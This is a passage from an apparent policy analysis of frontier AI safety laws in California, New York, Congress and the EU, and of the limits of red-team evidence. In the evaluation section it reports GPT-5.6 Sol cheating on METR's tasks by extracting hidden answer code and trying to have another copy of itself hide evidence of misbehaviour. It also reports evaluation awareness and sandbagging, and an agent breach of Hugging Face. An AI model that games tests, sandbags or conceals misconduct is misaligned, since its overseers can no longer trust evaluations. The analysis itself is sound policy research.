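Bargaining also removed at least one poorly drafted clause. An early version of RAISE specifically covered distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Its sponsors were probably reacting to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released a cheap and capable distilled model in January 2025. CSIS points out that the clause would not have covered a dangerous small model built with another technique. Legislatures will often make this mistake when they base laws on the latest technical news, and New York's slow process gave people time to catch it.

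Legislators have since revived the most contested clauses. Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement in May 2026, weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the FRONTIER Act includes one too. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down immediately, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Sponsors may therefore benefit from saving the text of removed clauses for later bills.

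### What companies want

OpenAI's position has changed with events. It called for the government to license powerful models in 2023, then opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

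This closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI turned its own failed test into a proposed clause within weeks, the clearest case so far of a developer doing so. The proposal would cost OpenAI less than it would have before July, because the company needed better monitoring anyway, and it would also bind OpenAI's competitors. That is no reason to reject it, but legislators should check whether a clause modelled on one incident would cover the next one.

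Anthropic published its own framework as a model for legislators. It would apply only to the largest developers and relies mainly on disclosure. CSIS found it lighter than the state laws and was surprised that it left out measures to protect model weights. Trade groups have concentrated on limiting state law. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

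### Cost, patchwork and timing

Opponents of state legislation complain most about a patchwork of conflicting laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on December 1, 2026 that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He said small businesses would bear particularly heavy costs and might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

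These difficulties are real, but few concern frontier safety. Only three states have passed laws on frontier developers, New York largely aligned its law with California's, and small businesses do not train frontier models. The patchwork of state laws could get worse if more states legislate, particularly on audits, where Illinois already differs from the other two.

CCIA's chief economist also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging what it costs a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident.

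Other opponents think legislators are acting too soon. Thad Claggett, the Republican who chairs the technology committee in Ohio's House, has eight AI bills before him and considers none ready for a vote. He wants laws that will not need revising as soon as they pass. Colorado's experience partly supports his view, since the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026. But xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the original, so Colorado had reasons to change it besides poor drafting.

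Supporters reply that Congress has left the states little choice. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can build on. The audit duty partly supports his view, since Congress can now compare one state that requires audits with two that do not. Supporters also have public opinion on their side. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

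### The contest between Congress and the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Republican leaders in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws by putting a 10-year moratorium on them in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it. House Republicans then failed to attach a ban on such laws to the annual defence bill. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a third attempt, through a package of bills on children's online safety.

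President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. Such an order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

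The administration had more success in Utah. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator from his own party in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

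The administration's letter stopped the Utah bill, though no federal statute or court ruling had blocked it. The administration probably has less influence in Democratic-run states, and Connecticut's Democratic governor signed his state's AI law three months after the Utah letter.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create a national version of the state laws. Besides the duties on disclosure, incident reports and audits, larger developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework. The very largest would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed organisation. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

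Most of the dispute has been over state law. The June 4 draft would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia, one of the signatories, said later. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the signatories.

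The sponsors narrowed the clause to three subjects before introducing the bill in July. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, then supported the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan.

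The July version gave the states little on frontier safety itself. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets and does not mention the draft's three-year limit. The word "new" is also ambiguous, since someone could read it as exempting existing laws, and courts might have needed years to settle the question.

On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that uses "floor preemption", meaning federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues add that her new version would require more incident reporting, and would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Floor preemption would protect Illinois's audit duty if that duty proved stricter than the federal one. It would also preserve much of the variation between states that companies want Congress to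 end. Someone would have to decide which law is stricter, which is hard when, for example, one sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and the other covers more kinds of incident.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 majority in the Senate in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Wiener won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Trahan now needs Republican votes in the House less, which probably explains why she can consider going ahead without Obernolte.

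She would still need some Republicans elsewhere. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Trump has opposed new guardrails, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Obernolte's support would matter more if it brought other Republicans with him. But giving up floor preemption to keep him could lose the votes of Democrats who want to protect their states' laws.

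Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. States may well act before Congress, because Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

### Politics or ignorance?

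Politics explains most of the delay once a bill exists. Obernolte understands the technology as well as anyone in Congress, and he still called the process "frustratingly slow". As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so he and Trahan split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. More technical training would not have shortened that wait. A lack of drafting knowledge also doesn't explain why California and New York dropped the audit duty, since both had already written it.

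Some of this is opposition rather than delay. The White House wanted HB 286 to fail, and it did. A legislature that understands a finding and votes no has kept up with the evidence, even if its critics think it chose badly.

A legislator who cannot judge whether an audit would catch anything has to rely on someone else's opinion, and companies have more staff to offer one. In Ohio, Claggett blames his committee's slow pace on the difficulty of the subject, while Christine Cockley, a Democrat sponsoring one of the bills, blames the industry's political influence, according to WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. Both could be right, because members who are unsure about a bill are easier to persuade against it.

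The record is also biased towards political explanations, because it documents the amendments, letters and votes on bills but not the findings that never led to one. On this record, politics is the better explanation for the FRONTIER Act, HB 286 and the lost audit clauses, but nobody can say how many red-team findings never became a bill because no one in a legislature understood them or recognised their importance.

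## What a red-team result can and cannot prove

A legislator can understand a red-team finding and still be unable to base a rule on it. A company facing a penalty will ask whether another tester would get the same result, where the law draws the line between passing and failing, and whether failing the test makes harm to people more likely. Red-teamers can usually show that a weakness exists, but these questions are much harder for them to answer.

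### Repeating the test

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming was concrete enough to use in regulation, or a vague practice "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". Teams at the time disagreed about its purpose and what counted as success. Feffer and colleagues wanted every organiser to answer certain questions in advance, including whether anyone else could reproduce the exercise. A year later Majumdar and colleagues still saw no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. They also thought the practice had become too narrow, because testers looked for flaws in single models when many failures come from interactions between a model, its users and the surrounding software. CSET adds that some practitioners do not think red-teaming has to be adversarial.

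Loose definitions would matter less if testers wrote down exactly what they did. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that many red-teaming campaigns are run in private and produce only a brief summary in a system card, which describes so little of the method that outsiders have almost no chance of repeating the work.

Even a well-documented test can give a different result when repeated, because a model's answers vary from run to run. When AISI repeated its 32-step network attack with a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 with the older version. Chance alone could easily produce that gap between two equally capable models. The newer version also finished a second simulation that the older one had failed to finish, so the improvement was probably real, but a company contesting a fine would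 point out that AISI had made only ten attempts with each version.

A clean result is less informative when testing time is short, because the hurried testers Feffer and colleagues studied may not have reached the risks that take longer to probe. A company that gives its testers a few days before a launch can truthfully report that they found little, even if longer testing might have found more.

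Employers can also signal that they don't want bad news. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when serious flaws are expensive to fix. One tester recalled that on the fifth day the boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another team found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, and its managers ordered it to stop the attacks. The sample is small and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, so the study can't show how common such pressure is at the American frontier developers. But any company that tests its own product against a launch date has the same incentive to avoid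 bad news.

### Models that recognise a test

A newer problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than before. They also report that some models in experiments have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

The possibility that a model behaves differently when tested casts much more doubt on good results than on bad ones. A model that carries out an attack during a test is evidently capable of it, but one that refuses or fails might not do the same when nobody is testing it.

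METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model reasoned at length about the test environment, and the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught all this. It would worry more about a later model with a much cleaner record, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A law that treats a clean test as a pass could therefore approve such a model. METR also thinks that outsiders cannot settle the matter by testing a finished model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

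### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

The same evaluation was mainly meant to measure capability. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, rather than the 80% AISI uses. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and published the results for each option.

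| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three choices are defensible. Counting the attempts as failures makes sense because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. Someone worried about hacking might count them as successes, because finding a hidden answer is the skill in question. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it is less neutral than it sounds. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

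If a statute had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Estimates can also be uncertain for reasons other than cheating. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so whether it exceeded a four-hour threshold would have been open to dispute.

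A drafter who sets a numerical limit in law has to specify how testers should score the attempts, and whether the estimate or the top of its range must stay below that limit. Somebody also needs the power to change these instructions, because a drafter would have had little reason to write a rule about cheating before models cheated as often as they do now.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

A capability threshold is worth setting only if crossing it makes harm more likely. The best evidence on whether it does comes from biology, where results from on-screen tests differ greatly from results in the laboratory.

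*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of on-screen tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A legislator who read only this study would have good reason to be alarmed.

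Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same worry in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

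The tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

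There were signs of a modest benefit. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. A pooled analysis put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis afterwards, so its result is better treated as tentative.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how large an increase the law treats as a concern. Vaccaro and colleagues give a five-fold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should count as a safety concern. The trial is good evidence against uplift that large, for these people and these models, because a five-fold increase would have produced about 25 successes in the group with models. But the trial cannot rule out a doubling. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial with the same 6.6% starting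 rate would need roughly 1,000 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting one. If legislators write "significant uplift" into a bill without a number, a court will have to decide how large a trial the company should have run.

The models are also old by now. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available with about two weeks of the trial left, and the paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They studied novices with four hours of training in using AI, and a skilled team might get far more out of the same models. But they also supplied a fully equipped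 laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

### What 300 failed attacks would show

If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and every one fails, the result suggests that the safeguards work.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is just under 1%. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/300, or 1%. The testers can reasonably rule out a success rate much above 1%, but they cannot rule out 1%. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million failures in a row.

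Even the 1% is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that future attempts will resemble those in the test. Real attackers learn from their failures, change methods and reuse whatever works. Bengio and colleagues note that rephrasing a harmful request has been enough to get past some models' safety training. Three hundred variations on one idea also provide much less evidence than 300 independent attempts. However, many successes would give an attacker nothing that a web search would not, so the 10,000 is not a forecast of harm.

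CSET says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about AI.

A statute that requires a "safe" model therefore requires something that no tester can certify. A strict court might find every developer in breach after the first successful attack on its model, while a lenient one might accept the developer's own tests as proof, which would give the best record to the company that looked least hard for flaws. Legislators can avoid both outcomes by imposing duties that can be checked against evidence, such as running a specified test, reporting the result and acting on it. They can also let a regulator order a company to fix a particular flaw, because one reproducible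 attack is enough to prove that the flaw exists.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Legislators will often have to decide before anyone runs the trial with 1,000 people. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and trace it to gaps in the science and to information that companies keep private. The biology trial is a good example, since its careful design is part of the reason its results are for last year's models. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in their report, so they do not propose a solution.

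*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before legislators adopt "highly committal policy". It calls for research on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to dangers that exist without it, and for a blueprint of policies suited to different conditions. The biology studies support the point about marginal risk. A legislator who had acted on the four-fold result from the screen might have passed a much tougher law than the laboratory result would justify, and such laws are hard to repeal.

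*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding proof can prevent anyone from obtaining it. Companies choose what to publish, and researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later find the document. The paper quotes a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". It also cites the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. By the same calculation as for the 300 attacks, nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

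The tobacco comparison is a fair warning about the motives of people who ask for more evidence about AI, but they may be right that there isn't much. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the best public trial on AI and biology is inconclusive.

Casper and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to document tests. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules at once. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. They answer the complaint that this would burden developers by pointing out that the largest ones have already promised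 to do the most demanding parts.

The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article also called for evaluation, red-teaming and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the law should make companies produce the evidence, and how much legislators may do in the meantime. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on the first question, because waiting for voluntary disclosure lets companies control the evidence on which others will judge them.

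Casper and colleagues may be too confident in process rules. One tester whom Ren and colleagues interviewed checked whether a government-developed chatbot would repeat anything on a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. An engineer who worked on AI-generated content for an e-commerce platform said that the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in the industry, to avoid regulators' attention. In either case, testers could produce plenty of documents without learning much about what the models might do. Casper and colleagues would sensibly say that outsiders must be able to inspect the documents, but the outsiders would then need a standard for judging whether a test is useful.

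### Reporting and testing standards

No such standard is generally accepted yet. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a growing consensus among governments with very different approaches to regulation that AI evaluation needs to improve promptly. There is less agreement on the method. CSET wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to collect and publish best practices for testing. NIST issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse risk in 2025, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* still cited that draft in July 2026. That paper proposes a pass-or-fail threshold for tests of uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

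Vaccaro and colleagues offer detailed rules for uplift studies. Researchers would compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They would register their plans in advance with a government institute, under restricted access, and recruit enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Hong and colleagues had a control group and registered their plans, but they understandably had no group for the model alone, since a chatbot cannot do physical lab work.

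A small, weak study often finds no significant difference, which a company can then present as reassuring. The most useful proposal for lawmakers comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who would require an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set beforehand. A weak study fails that test, so a company would gain nothing by running one.

Their main measure divides the success rate of people with the model by the success rate of people without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a signal for the highest scrutiny. But if even one novice in the control group succeeded by luck, the ratio would be finite. The ratio is also the same whether success rises from 10% to 50% or from one in a million to five in a million, so a regulator would want to see both rates.

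Speed is also a problem, because a large study with human participants can take months while developers update their models from week to week. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set threshold. These predictions would have to be based on past trials, and few exist. Hong and colleagues found that strong benchmark scores may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

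Reporting standards could come sooner because they don't require agreement on what counts as dangerous. A minimum report might give the model version, the safeguards in place, the testers' time and number of attempts, the scoring rule and the range of uncertainty. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol already comes fairly close. It gives the result under each scoring rule and discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

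## Duties on developers to test models and publish the results

Without an accepted standard for testing, lawmakers have had to decide how much to demand of developers. President Biden ordered developers to give the government their red-team results. The European Union requires them to run tests. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a large developer's biologists switch off a new model's safeguards a month before launch and find that it gives expert-level help with producing a dangerous pathogen. With the safeguards on, the model refuses almost every such request, but one tester gets past the safeguards. Only the company knows about these results so far.

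### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-team test results. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the order itself listed the subjects to report on, starting with help with biological weapons.

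Strictly, the order required companies to report test results, though people often describe it as a duty to red-team. During that first period it covered the results of any relevant tests a company had conducted, so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with pathogens had no such results to report.

The developer in the example tested its model, so it would have had to send officials the result and a description of its safeguards. It would not have had to publish anything, and the order gave officials no power to stop the launch. Still, the government would have heard about the pathogen directly from the people who found the problem.

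President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress to end the duty because Biden had created it by executive order.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires companies to evaluate such models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and the company must also assess and reduce the risks it finds. A developer that never checked whether its model could help with pathogens would have had nothing to report under Biden's order, but would probably be breaking the law in Europe.

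Few standardised protocols for testing models exist. The EU's substitute is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter sets out the steps in detail. Signing is voluntary, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

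The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them, for instance by demanding information or access to a model. The Commission has therefore had those powers for only about four months.

### The Code's steps, from risk to release

A company that signs the Code first writes a framework that sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires and the company's criteria for accepting a risk. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This requirement is unusual and could be very useful to legislators planning ahead. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before putting its model on the market, and give an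 unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, within five business days of finalizing it.

The developer then takes each model through a cycle:

1. Identify the risks. The developer compiles a list, using what it knows about the model, similar models, past incidents and near misses. The Code adds some risks to every developer's list, including chemical and biological weapons, so nobody can leave pathogens out.
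2. Write scenarios. One might describe a small group that uses the model in place of the trained virologist it lacks.
3. Analyse each risk. The developer gathers outside information from scientific literature, incident databases and the like, tests the model, works out how the harm could unfold and estimates how large the risk is.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable under the criteria in the framework.
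5. If it isn't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

CSET explains that the developer repeats the cycle until it judges every risk it has identified to be acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises a measure that requires companies to base their "go/no-go decisions" on that judgement. After the pathogen finding, the developer would almost certainly have to repeat the cycle at least once, because one tester has already got past the safeguards.

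The Code also requires thorough testing. A model may look harmless when given one short attempt and no tools, even if a patient user could get much more out of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model, with methods such as extra computing time, software tools and further training. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, which matters if it can recognise a test.

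Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model, its risks and its safeguards. Under the commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary". AI Office officials could therefore read a full account of the pathogen tests before launch while the public sees a paragraph or nothing.

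The system is weak at step 4 because the Code requires companies to have criteria and justify them, but lets them write the criteria themselves. The AI Office can challenge a lenient criterion only if its staff have the time and expertise to notice it. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter were worried about this. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

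### What SB 53 and RAISE require

California and New York do not prescribe a test. *California SB 53* (2025), cited here from AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, reviews both before release, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. Because the developer must comply with its own framework, breaking it now risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

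New York copied most of this text. California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's new office for frontier AI may also write rules and consider additional publication requirements, so it could ask companies to publish more about testing without another vote in the legislature. Unless the office uses that power, the two laws will differ little.

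In both states, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It does not have to cover the model's dangers.

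Large developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- anything else they did to meet their framework.

Developers can put all this in an ordinary system card. The developer in the example would have to disclose in some form that it had assessed the risk from biological weapons and what it had found. A candid company might write that the model without safeguards gives expert-level help with several stages of developing a weapon, that it has added its strictest protections and that one tester still got past them. A less candid company might write that it evaluated biological risk and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

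Neither statute sets a minimum length or level of detail for a summary. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that left out the successful tester might well be misleading, but a court would have to decide.

The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It should not publish the model's answers about the pathogen, for example. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and it must keep the full version for five years. The trade secrets exception is the most open to abuse, because a company could plausibly claim that its testing methods are commercially valuable.

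A company may publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, which gives outsiders no time to respond beforehand. If the biologists make their discovery three weeks after launch, the company does not have to issue a new report until it releases another model or a substantially modified version, and its own framework determines what counts as substantial. The finding alone would not usually be a reportable safety incident either, because most of the incidents the two laws define involve actual harm. The European Code, by contrast, requires the developer to keep monitoring a model after launch and reassess it when the risk changes.

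### Models that stay inside the company

If the developer cancels the launch and gives the model to its own researchers, it no longer has to publish a transparency report, because both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The pathogen finding could then stay out of public view altogether.

A large developer's framework has to cover risks from internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company chooses the alternative schedule and notifies the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it. The summaries are confidential, so legislators would depend on officials to pass on what mattered.

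New York's exemption from public-records requests seems to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. The reference would have been correct if New York had kept California's arrangement of the clauses, which suggests that the error came from copying California's law. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended.

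### What the developer decides

Both laws let the company set the threshold, choose the tests, and decide how hard to push the model in testing and which safeguards are enough. The company also has to interpret "expert-level assistance", a phrase the laws use in their definitions of catastrophic risk but don't define.

That phrase could decide the pathogen case. Both laws exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so repeating a textbook doesn't count, but working out why a particular experiment keeps failing probably does. The company also has to judge whether the help creates a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of a billion dollars in damage. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was inconclusive, so the company and its critics could both cite it, and the statutes don't settle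 who is right.

New York's legislature originally wanted to give companies less discretion. The table compares the bill it passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the amended text.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
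| Records of tests | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, kept for five years after the model's withdrawal | Published summaries only |
| State access to the safety document | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No express right of access, though the office may make rules |
| The company's own use of the model | Largely treated as deployment | Confidential summaries to the state |

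Under the original text, the developer would have had to show that its remaining safeguards made the pathogen risk reasonable, or withhold the model. Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair for "unreasonable risk", a term that a company would have had to interpret before launch and a court might have interpreted differently afterwards. It was weaker for the clause on test records, which was one of the more specific parts of the bill and was also removed.

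### The two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws, because testing would mostly follow from its duties on safety frameworks and continuing assessment. The under secretary would write the detailed rules and could decide some matters that California leaves to companies, such as how much a summary of a biology test must include.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers.

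Moran's bill would greatly change how the pathogen finding was handled. The developer would have to report it to the government within a week, whether or not it planned to release the model, and a later president could not cancel that duty by executive order. But requiring companies to report what they find, without requiring them to test, gives them a reason to test less. The bill would work much better if combined with a testing requirement.

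### Is a published framework enough?

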